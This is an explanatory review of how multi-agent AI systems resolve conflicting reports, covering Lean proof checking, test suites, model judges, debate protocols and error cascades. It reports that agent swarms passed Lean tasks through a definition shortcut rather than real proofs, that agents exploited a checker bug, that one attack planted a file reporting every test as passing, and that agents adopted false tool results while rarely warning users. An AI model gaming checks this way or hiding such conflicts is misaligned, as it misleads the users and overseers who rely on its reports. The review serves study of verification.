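Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, separates three questions: whether the statement follows from the axioms, whether the kernel is sound, and whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. If the kernel is sound, a pass shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but it can't show that the statement expresses the intended claim.

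Mistakes in the statement or its definitions cause problems in practice. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, reports that one group of agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. In *AI4SLT* (2026), which formalised part of statistical learning theory, agents kept failing to prove three statements and proposed ever larger rewrites. A person then constructed counterexamples showing that the statements were wrong. Repeated failure is therefore a reason to recheck the statement as well as the proof.

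An agent may also get around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success without producing a properly checked proof. The paper recommends listing the axioms that each proof uses and forbidding commands that rely on more than the kernel.

The kernel can have bugs too. The release notes of Lean (2026) describe one, fixed in July 2026, that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. A second checker, nanoda, didn't share this bug but had another, so a carefully written proof could have passed both. Lean also reports a case in which nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the main kernel. These bugs matter most when an agent is searching for any way to pass the check. Running several independently written kernels helps because, as a presentation by Lean (2026) notes, a disagreement between them can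 reveal a bug that none of them would catch alone.

A checked proof should overrule any number of votes against the statement it proves. Before using the proof to settle a claim made in ordinary language, someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

### Test suites and database lookups

A test suite covers only some of the situations in which a program will run. *Veritas* (2026) took correct solutions from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and damaged them, for example by reversing a comparison. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 damaged solutions. Fifteen of those 44 still worked exactly like the originals, so the tests missed at most 29 of the other 118, or about 25 per cent. The tests for a similar set of scientific tasks missed at most 22 per cent. Agents make different mistakes from these artificial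 ones, so the rates may not apply to their work.

Tests can also reject correct work. In 2024, OpenAI had people review a sample of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues. The reviewers flagged 61.1 per cent of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, according to *Multi-step SWE* (2026). *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in its own verifiers, of which 24 caused correct work to be rejected and 2 caused incorrect work to be accepted. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. Because of one of the 2 defects, a verifier gave full marks to a program that was supposed to simulate a fluid but only evaluated the exact solutions printed in the task description.

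Models that write their own tests make similar mistakes. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 model-written verifiers that had rejected valid solutions, in some cases because the agent had used tools the user had authorised. Eight of the verifiers had never fully passed a correct example while the model was writing them. The other eight had passed correct examples, but only ones that happened to satisfy the mistaken rule. Before letting a test suite overrule a vote, the orchestrator should run it on several different correct solutions and some deliberately wrong ones. It should also keep the tests where the subagent can't change them. In *Multi-step SWE*, one attack planted a file that reported every test as passing.

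A lookup can return an outdated value or the wrong record, as earlier examples showed. A tool that changes records can also report a change that never happened. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) audited 34 such tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. The clearest was in a clinical benchmark, where a tool reported every update as successful although the system was designed not to save any. A success message shows only that the tool received the request, so the orchestrator has to read the record again to confirm the change.

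### How reliable are model judges?

A model judge can assess claims that no test covers, but it often makes the same mistakes as the agents it judges. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three patches, each written by a different model, for each of 500 software issues. The patches it chose solved 78.2 per cent of the issues, while the best of the three models alone solved 76.8 per cent. At least one patch worked for 84.4 per cent of the issues, so the verifier chose a failing patch over a working one for 6.2 per cent of them.

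Adding judges may not help much. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 small models judged whether answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time and the best panel of three 89.61 per cent. The judges also saw the reference answer, which an orchestrator facing a real conflict doesn't have. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, even a unanimous panel of ten judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

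A judge's accuracy also depends on the task and the instructions. One small model in *SLMJury* judged 71 per cent of a set of pronoun questions correctly when it gave an immediate verdict, and 95 per cent when it reasoned first. On mathematics, however, 8 of 13 judges did better with immediate verdicts. Telling one judge to be lenient cut its accuracy from 87 to 77 per cent, while the same instruction barely affected a stronger one. An orchestrator therefore needs error rates measured on the type of claim it is checking and with the prompt it gives the judge.

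The judge's stated confidence is a poor substitute for those rates. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of answers in which one was correct and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4o was right 50 per cent of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 39 percentage points. The most accurate model, Qwen3-235B, was right 77 per cent of the time, with an average gap of 12 points. These are older models, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4.

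Evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found this bias in all five of the 2026 language models it tested, although the older bias of favouring an answer because of its position had almost disappeared. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no length bias in 21 judges, but used only one set of instructions and one measure of length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some models preferred padded answers while Claude preferred shorter ones, but all the models correctly chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete.

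Judges may also favour familiar text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which judges favoured their own answers or those of related models, and others that linked this preference to how predictable the judge finds the text. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so some of the apparent bias may be accurate judgement. An orchestrator is safer using a judge from a different model family than the subagents, provided that the judge is also accurate.

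### Auditing the point where reasoning diverges

A judge that reads several long answers may miss the one step that separates them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, instead show the judge only the places where the agents' reasoning diverges. Their method, AgentAuditor, works as follows:

1. A program splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
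2. It places the steps in a tree. If a step's embedding is similar enough to a step already at that point, the two share a branch. Otherwise the new step starts its own branch.
3. Wherever the tree splits, a model called the auditor receives the shared steps before the split, the next few steps on each branch, and the number of agents behind each.
4. The auditor chooses a branch by checking its facts and arithmetic, its logic, whether it respects the conditions of the question, whether its assumptions are justified, and whether it includes unnecessary steps.
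5. The process repeats at the next split until it reaches an answer.

The system can keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong. If the branches lead to different answers, the auditor compares them again. If that comparison fails, the system uses the majority answer.

In one example, three agents calculated how many pizzas six friends would need. One agent added cheese and pepperoni slices together, although the two kinds had different numbers of slices. Another counted the host as a seventh eater. The auditor rejected both lines of reasoning at the step where each went wrong and chose the third agent's answer.

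Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on splits between a correct and an incorrect branch. They balanced the examples so that the auditor couldn't succeed by always choosing the more popular branch. They compared it with a majority vote and a single judge that read all the agents' reasoning. The first four rows of this table are averages over four ways of organising the agents.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Single judge | AgentAuditor |
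|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7% | 83.3% | 87.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 17.8% | 18.1% | 22.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.3% | 67.6% | 69.7% |
| MuSiQue (questions needing several facts) | 29.8% | 30.5% | 34.2% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 59.9% | 58.5% | 63.4% |

On GSM8K questions where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the single judge. Where the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the majority's answer 97 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the judge. AgentAuditor also used 973 tokens per question instead of 1,762, because it read only the steps around each split.

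A check improves on a vote only if it corrects more wrong majority answers than it overturns correct ones. The published percentages for the 3,000 TriviaQA questions imply that the single judge corrected about 152 wrong majority answers but overturned about 192 correct ones. AgentAuditor corrected slightly fewer, about 137, but did better overall because it overturned only about 32 correct answers.

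Part of this advantage came from training, which the single judge didn't receive. Without training, AgentAuditor scored 60.9 per cent on TriviaQA, still above both the vote and the judge, so examining the splits helped too. The agents were small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the improvement shrank as they got stronger. With the strongest model tested on GSM8K, the improvement was 0.4 to 0.7 points.

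The method also can't find a correct answer that no agent gave. On MuSiQue, no agent gave the correct answer in 83 per cent of the cases where the majority was wrong. If all the agents share an error, the tree may not split, so the orchestrator needs evidence from outside the reports.

### When tools contradict each other or the model

Tools can supply that evidence, but agents often accept it too readily. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, 14 models were given plausible but false tool results on questions they had answered correctly without a tool. They switched to the false answer 56 per cent of the time after a search, 34 per cent after running code and 27 per cent after a subagent's report. When the search results contained an unrelated value, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, 13 per cent of final answers still included it. Four stronger models, including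 Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, gave up correct answers for plausible false search results 33 to 40 per cent of the time.

Agents often noticed the conflict and still passed on the false result. When two Qwen models adopted a false result from running code, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88 to 96 per cent of cases and the correct value in 64 to 73 per cent. Across the search and code tasks, agents warned the user in only 4.2 per cent of the answers in which they adopted a false result.

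The opposite mistake is to ignore tools that are right. *MemToC* tested for both mistakes in small open models whose own answers it had already checked. Four of these models kept their own correct answer only 7 to 17 per cent of the time when the tool result was wrong. When the tool was right and the model wrong, they followed the tool 86 to 93 per cent of the time. Extra training made one model keep its correct answers more often, up from 11 to 53 per cent, but it also made the model follow correct tool results less often, down from 86 to 58 per cent. The model had become more sceptical of tools in general without getting much better at telling which results were wrong.

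Prompts had a similar but smaller effect in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. Telling agents to compare search results with what they already knew reduced their use of false results from 75 to 68 per cent, but also lowered their accuracy with correct results from 94 to 91 per cent. Telling them to investigate conflicts with more tool calls reduced their use of false results only to 70 per cent, but did not change their accuracy with correct ones. For code, the same instruction reduced the use of false results from 40 to 30 per cent.

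Tools can also contradict one another. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents tasks in which tools returned incomplete, inconsistent or differently formatted results, but an agent could still recover the right answer. Voting between the tools did not reliably find it. The agent had to check whether each result was complete, convert the results to the same form and resolve any remaining contradictions. Twelve models succeeded on 14 to 46 per cent of these tasks. Hints about how to recover helped more than extra reasoning time.

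More tool calls aren't enough unless the agent uses them to investigate the conflict. In *KC-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle conflicting information, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax-M3 made similarly long sequences of tool calls, but MiniMax-M3 still did poorly on retail tasks with conflicting identities.

### Acting, checking again or leaving the conflict open

After checking a claim, the orchestrator may still be unsure. As in Williamson's example, the cost of each mistake determines how probable the claim must be before it acts. Suppose that merging a faulty patch costs B hours of repair and refusing a correct one costs D hours of delay. If the patch is correct with probability P, merging has an expected cost of (1 − P)B and refusing has an expected cost of PD. Merging is cheaper when

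P > B/(B + D).

If B is 40 hours and D is 10, the threshold is 40/50, or 80 per cent.

The orchestrator can also leave the conflict open and ask a person. If this costs H hours, including the wait, and the person always finds the right answer, asking is the cheapest option when

H/D < P < 1 − H/B.

With H at 4 hours, the orchestrator should refuse the patch if the probability is below 40 per cent, merge it if the probability is above 90 per cent, and ask in between. If H were more than BD/(B + D), which is 8 hours here, asking would never be worthwhile. These thresholds lead to a different decision for each version of the opening example.

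| Evidence | Probability that the patch is correct | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent acceptances | 93% | Merge |
| Three copied acceptances | 70% | Ask a person |
| Three independent acceptances, verifier rejects | 61% | Ask a person |
| Three copied acceptances, verifier rejects | 23% | Refuse |

Another check is worth running if its result could change the action and it takes less time than it is expected to save. In the 61 per cent case, suppose a second verifier has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently. A pass would raise the probability to 88 per cent, and the orchestrator would still ask a person. A rejection would lower it to 17 per cent, and the orchestrator could refuse without asking. The second check would reduce the expected loss from 4 hours to 3.13, so it is worth running if it takes less than about 50 minutes.

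Checks can be even more valuable when the sources agree. When three sources independently accept a patch, it still has a 7 per cent chance of being faulty, so merging it at once loses an expected 2.9 hours. Running the verifier first, and asking a person if it rejects the patch, reduces the expected loss to 1.2 hours. The check is therefore worth up to 1.7 hours, twice as much as in the 61 per cent case.

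*Agent-centric Information Access* (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with a few sources and consulting more only if the answers are inconsistent or incomplete. This saves money on easy questions, but the search ends just as quickly when every source makes the same mistake. An orchestrator that uses this strategy should still check some unanimous answers, especially before an action that is hard to reverse.

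The orchestrator should report the disagreement if it doesn't know how serious a mistake would be, which is often the case, or if the user will make the decision anyway. It can say, for example, that three reviewers approved the patch after reading the same file, but a regression test failed, and include the test output. In *MemToC*, two people who reviewed 100 conflicts generally preferred answers that stated the disagreement to ones that silently chose a side. If neither source was right, they preferred an explicit statement of uncertainty to an unexplained refusal.

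## Does discussion between agents resolve their conflicts?

An orchestrator can send conflicting reports back to the subagents and let them argue instead of merging the reports itself. In the usual protocol, multi-agent debate, each agent first answers alone, then reads other agents' answers and reasoning and revises its own answer. The orchestrator either takes a vote on the latest answers after a few rounds or lets the agents continue until enough of them agree. Versions differ mainly in which answers each agent reads. In a decentralised debate, every agent reads all the others' answers, while in a sparse one it reads only some of them. In a centralised debate, a single agent reads all the answers and writes the updated one.

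The orchestrator has the agents' first answers before any discussion starts, so discussion is worth the extra computation only if it does better than a vote on those answers. Doing better than a single agent isn't enough.

### Debate against a vote on first answers

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison with five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense.

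| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote on first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Longer debates did worse. With Qwen2.5, decentralised debate averaged 73.8 per cent after two rounds and 70.5 per cent after five. Arithmetic strongly affected these averages, since the vote got 99 per cent of those questions right and the two-round debate only 76 per cent. Without arithmetic, both methods average about 73 per cent with Qwen2.5, while the vote still leads by about two points with Llama. The results are therefore weak evidence that debate does harm, but they give an orchestrator little reason to use it.

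Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of an agent that only counts answers. The agent keeps a score for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. When it reads the previous round's answers, including its own, it adds one point to an answer for each time it appears. Let p be the agent's probability of giving the right answer. If the average p of the agents it reads equals its own, then

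expected p after the round = p before the round.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Suppose the right answer has 6 of an agent's 10 points, and the agent reads five answers that are each right with probability 0.6. On average three of them are right, which gives the right answer 9 of 15 points, still 60 per cent. In any one debate, its share might rise to 67 per cent because four of the answers are right, or fall to 53 per cent because only two are.

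Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate even when it doesn't change how accurate each agent is. If three independent agents are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time. If they talk until all adopt the answer of one agent chosen at random, each is still right 70 per cent of the time, but the vote's accuracy falls to 70 per cent.

The theorem assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasoning behind them, and several later papers drop this assumption. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) lets agents give more weight to confident answers. If confident answers are more likely to be right, the probability of a right answer tends to rise from round to round. In the example above, if right answers earned 1.2 points and wrong ones 0.8, that probability would rise from 60 to about 63 per cent on average. The paper also recommends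 more varied first answers, which improve the starting point but not the discussion itself. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar rise by training models to criticise what they read. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the neutrality theorem alongside one by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat the first vote under other assumptions. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because they describe different kinds of agent.

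Choi and colleagues tried a simpler change, in which agents that had agreed with the majority kept their answers. This raised the two-round average for Qwen2.5 from about 73 to 76 per cent, still slightly below the plain vote. When they used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, the average rose above 82 per cent, which suggests that agents in ordinary debates often switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

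### When discussion does better than a vote

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the gain from discussion into three parts:

gain = H·R + N·I − V·L.

V is the share of questions that the first vote gets right, H is the share it gets wrong although at least one agent has the right answer, and N is the share on which no agent has it. Discussion finds the right answer on a fraction R of the questions in H and a fraction I of those in N, but turns right answers into wrong ones on a fraction L of those in V. Suppose V is 70 per cent, H is 20 and N is 10. If discussion recovers 40 per cent of H and 10 per cent of N but loses 5 per cent of V, accuracy rises by 8 + 1 − 3.5 = 5.5 percentage points. If it loses 15 per cent of V and the other rates stay the same, accuracy falls by 1.5 points.

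In their tests, debates among four agents were more accurate than a vote on 20 samples at a matched budget, scoring 74.8 per cent against 71.6 with Qwen3-4B and 60.1 against 58.2 with OLMo 3 7B. Much of the gain for Qwen3 came from one set of 60 questions on morality, where accuracy rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Without that set, debate's lead with Qwen3 shrinks to 0.8 points.

A further experiment gives better evidence that agents do more than count each other's answers. Zhao and colleagues removed the stated answers from other agents' reasoning, then showed a model either correct or incorrect reasoning of the same length. Both models they tested, on both datasets, favoured the right answer more after seeing correct reasoning than after seeing incorrect reasoning.

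Agents also abandoned right answers during discussion. In one test, slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B discussed 300 questions over five rounds. The accuracy of their vote rose from 72.3 to 76.3 per cent, but the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 84.0 to 76.3 per cent. An orchestrator that keeps the first answers can still use a test or a verifier to recover the right ones that agents abandoned.

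*Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which controls when the discussion stops and which agents read each other's answers. It measures a model's belief by the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The discussion ends early only if more than two thirds of the agents agree and those agents hold more than 80 per cent of the total belief. Suppose five of seven agents agree with a belief of 0.6 each, and the two dissenters have a belief of 0.9 each. The majority is large enough, but it holds only 3.0/4.8, or about 63 per cent, of the belief, so the discussion continues.

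Which agents read each other next depends on how divided they are. If the leading group still holds more than half of the belief, the least confident agent in the most uncertain group reads the most confident agent from a group that disagrees with it, while the other agents read confident agents who support them. If no group holds more than half, the most confident agents in each group become leaders, and the rest read only them. After at most three rounds, the system returns the most common answer.

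| Test | Vote on one model's samples | Best other discussion method | Belief-calibrated consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 76.7% | 78.9% | 80.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.1% | 76.5% | 78.5% |

All six of the other discussion methods also beat the sampled vote on both tests. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, the same model for which Choi and colleagues found no benefit, so the results seem to depend on the questions and the protocol as well as the model. Reading agents who disagreed also helped, since accuracy fell to 79.0 per cent on MATH and 77.2 per cent on MMLU when agents read only those who supported them. Like any weighting by confidence, the method works only if confident agents are right more often.

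### Facts that only one agent knows

A vote on first answers can't help if every agent has too little evidence to answer correctly. Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour one option, but facts known only to individuals make another option better. Suppose four subagents must choose between patches A and B. They all know the same two points in favour of A, and each knows a different point in favour of B. If all points count equally, each subagent sees two points for A and one for B, so all four vote for A. But together they know four points for B and only two for A.

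Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in August 2026. Groups of four agents discussed choices between two options, such as which candidate to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time in groups running Claude Mythos 5, but only 17 to 36 per cent of the time in groups running the other models, which is worse than chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right in nearly every episode, so the models could weigh the evidence correctly, and the failure came from how the groups shared or used it.

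Anthropic compares this with human groups, where people mostly discuss what everyone already knows. They either never mention private facts or give them too little weight once a consensus has formed. An orchestrator can avoid much of this problem by asking each subagent for its facts and reading them together, if they fit in its context. Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter more is riskier, because it would also make them easier to mislead.

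Agents can also lose facts they have already shared. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual facts through discussions of 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 split each case into short facts and marked as critical those that could change the judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer, yes or no, and wrote an opening post that mentioned all its facts. In three further rounds, the agents read others' posts and rewrote their own, and were told to keep the facts as far as possible. By the end, 22 to 72 per cent of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's post, depending on the model, the type of case and which agents read whose posts.

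Rewriting alone explains only part of the loss. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 lost 19 per cent of the critical facts when each agent revised its post three times without reading the others, and 68 per cent when the agents discussed them. The prompt asked for a single paragraph in the style of a social media user, which probably also contributed. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60 per cent of the critical facts, compared with 32 per cent for groups of GPT-4.1 alone. But groups of Gemini alone kept 65 per cent and groups of Qwen alone kept 72 per cent, so the mixed groups may have done better than GPT-4.1 simply because they included those two models.

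Wan and colleagues tested whether discussion changes decisions, using 100 dilemmas on which nearly all people agreed. Among cases that a single model judged correctly from the full story, the majority judgment after discussion was wrong in 19.2 per cent. Lost facts are a likely cause, but the agents also started with partial evidence and an assigned answer, so the figure doesn't show how many of the errors came from the discussion itself.

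### Pressure on the agent that decides

An orchestrator that reads all the reports and decides alone can also give in to a majority. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave one deciding agent the answers and arguments of five peers, some of them secretly instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models stayed fairly accurate with one or two such peers, but accuracy fell sharply with three. When all five argued for a wrong answer, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10 per cent of the time.

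An agent can reasonably follow its peers if they are usually right. But if five independent peers are each right 70 per cent of the time and split three to two, two votes on each side cancel out and the majority counts as only one vote. A deciding agent that is right 80 per cent of the time on its own should therefore keep its answer when that majority disagrees. The peers in this experiment misled the agent on purpose, but honest peers that share a mistake could put the same pressure on it.

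Accuracy also fell as a single misleading peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, and peers running stronger models were more persuasive. Ko and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but found a similar weakness in a reasoning model. An orchestrator could reduce the effect of length by asking every subagent for its evidence in the same short format.

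### Two debaters and a judge

AI safety researchers also use "debate" to mean two models arguing for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers chose human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single adviser argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

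The results for model judges varied. These are the figures for six models to which the researchers had given no false beliefs.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The comparison with people is uneven, because most of the models already answered most of the questions correctly and had less room to improve. When the researchers put a false belief in the prompts of half the model judges, accuracy started near 50 per cent. Debate then raised it by ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o, but barely changed it for the other three commercial models. The paper's title therefore overstates the contrast.

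Carro and colleagues also let panels of judges talk to one another after the debate. Discussion did not improve the accuracy of human judges, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, having to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, while panels that voted instead ended at 53.8 per cent. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54 per cent of the time when the panel had to agree and 25 per cent of the time when it didn't. Without that requirement, judges who began with the right answer gave it up more often (26 per cent) than those who began with the wrong one (18 per cent).

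Discussion helped only panels that mixed models and personas. It raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in mixed panels of seven judges, but accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent in panels of seven Claude judges. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority changed their minds more often when they were wrong than when they were right.

### Discussion as repeated merging

*Conciliation through Iterated Belief Merging* (Gauwin, Konieczny and Marquis) formally models how agreement depends on the agents' willingness to defer. In each round, a merging operator combines all the agents' beliefs, and each agent then revises its own beliefs using the result. A credulous agent accepts the merged result and uses its earlier beliefs only to choose among the possibilities the result leaves open. A sceptical agent keeps to the possibilities it already allowed and uses the merged result to choose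 among them. The process stops when a round changes nothing. The agents have a consensus if at least one possibility fits all their beliefs and the integrity constraint.

Discussion between sceptical agents always ends, but it ends in consensus only if they had one at the start. Each round can only narrow the possibilities an agent accepts, so the agent never returns to one it has ruled out.

Credulous agents sometimes reach a consensus. In one example, three professors discuss what kind of colleague to hire. The first wants a good researcher, a good manager, or both, but no teaching experience. The second wants a pure researcher or a pure teacher, with no managerial skills. The third wants all three qualities. Under the max rule, the merged result allows any candidate with exactly two of the three. The first professor accepts only one of these candidates, the researcher and manager who doesn't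 teach. All three candidates are equally close to what the other two professors want, so those two accept any of them. In the next round, all the professors settle on the first professor's choice, although neither of the others would have accepted it at the start.

In another example, four credulous agents end up in two opposed pairs. Gauwin and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that credulous agents always stop under the sum, max and leximax rules. Every case they tried with up to three agents and three claims stopped in fewer than five rounds.

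Repeating the merge doesn't improve the merging rule. The sum rule with Hamming distances satisfies IC5 and IC6, the postulates on combining the results of two panels, but its repeated version satisfies neither.

In the patch example, even credulous reviewers have no reason to change their answers during this kind of discussion, because the sum rule gives a three-way tie that includes each reviewer's own report. If a fourth reviewer also returns (1,1,1), that result becomes the only winner, and after one round all four credulous reviewers support merging the patch, though none has seen any new evidence. An orchestrator that kept only the final reports would count four votes for the merge, although two of those reviewers opposed it before the discussion.

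## How does one agent's error spread through a pipeline?

An agent that relies on another agent's output can inherit an error from it, even if the two never hold a discussion. If more agents then rely on the result, the error spreads. Researchers call this an error cascade, and it has two main mechanisms.

In a chain, each agent takes an earlier agent's output as its input. If one subagent misreads a log and reports that the fault is in the cache, the next may write a patch for the cache, and a third may test only the cache. Later agents often lack the evidence that would expose the mistake. An error can also spread through herding, where each agent has evidence that would expose the mistake but sets it aside because the earlier verdicts it sees seem to outweigh it.

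### Herding on earlier verdicts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that herding can be rational for each individual. Suppose reviewers judge a patch one after another. Each has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time, and sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Good and bad patches are equally common, and a reviewer who finds the evidence for and against the patch balanced follows their own private evidence.

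The first reviewer reports what their evidence suggests. The second does the same, because even if the two disagree, their evidence is equally strong. If the first two verdicts agree, the third reviewer's best choice is to copy them, even with evidence pointing the other way, because that evidence is outnumbered two to one. The third verdict then adds no new information, so the fourth reviewer is in the same position and copies too, as does everyone after that. If the first two verdicts disagree, they cancel out, and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first.

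Two reviewers in a row are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. They split the rest of the time, and the process starts again. The probability that the herd eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 15.5 per cent.

Eleven reviewers who vote without seeing one another's verdicts produce a wrong majority about 8 per cent of the time. Reviewers who see and follow one another's verdicts are together about as accurate as five independent voters, and adding more of them doesn't improve their accuracy.

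An orchestrator that sees only the final verdicts can badly misjudge their strength. Eleven independent approvals from such reviewers would favour the patch by about 11,000 to 1. If the reviewers reported in sequence, only the first two approvals count as evidence, and the odds are 5.4 to 1. In that case, one failure on an independent test that is right 90 per cent of the time should outweigh all eleven approvals. Bikhchandani and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why mass behaviour can be fragile.

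Language models respond to what others have done, though they don't calculate these odds exactly. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts had shared it. They almost never shared a post when 2 of 10 contacts had, but did so far more often when 20 of 100 had, so the number of earlier choices mattered as well as the proportion. Measuring how a single agent responded was enough to predict whether a post would spread through a whole network. A designer could therefore test one reviewer with different numbers of earlier verdicts before building a large panel.

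A cascade requires feedback as well as conformity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out that many experiments show a model a majority answer supplied by the researchers. In a cascade, each agent's answer becomes part of what later agents see, which can turn an early accident into a majority.

### How a chain makes a false figure look reliable

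Earlier research on failures in multi-agent systems mostly classified them. The best-known classification, MAST (Cemri et al., 2025), sorts failures from more than 1,600 recorded runs into 14 types under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. Later studies plant a known error and follow it from agent to agent.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested how errors spread through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the report for internal consistency. Each agent received only the previous agent's text. After the first stage, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions, changing amounts of money by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

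In one example, the researcher's notes gave Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, an error that anyone with the filing could have spotted. The analyst then used the false figure to calculate an increase of 8.3 per cent, which a reader could check only by redoing the calculation. The writer attributed the increase to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, who had no source documents, approved the report because its parts agreed with one another. The figure looked better supported after each step, although no agent had found evidence for it.

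Singh and Pawar describe an error as moving through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible error. They placed the same automatic check at each handoff and measured how often it missed planted errors.

| Handoff | State of the false figure | Errors missed by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | Raw fact | 24.6% |
| Analyst to writer | Derived figure | 48.3% |
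| Writer to reviewer | Narrative | 89.3% |

Singh and Pawar model the chain as a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the present one. Multiplying the three rates gives a predicted error survival rate of 10.6 per cent, but the actual rate was 16.2 per cent. They attribute the difference to changes in how the agents wrote numbers, which prevented the check from matching them.

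The three checks also tended to miss the same errors. The first caught 75.4 per cent of all errors, and adding the other two raised the total only to 76.9 per cent. If their misses had been independent, the three together would have caught 89.4 per cent. Repeating a check along a chain therefore has the same weakness as asking several similar models to vote.

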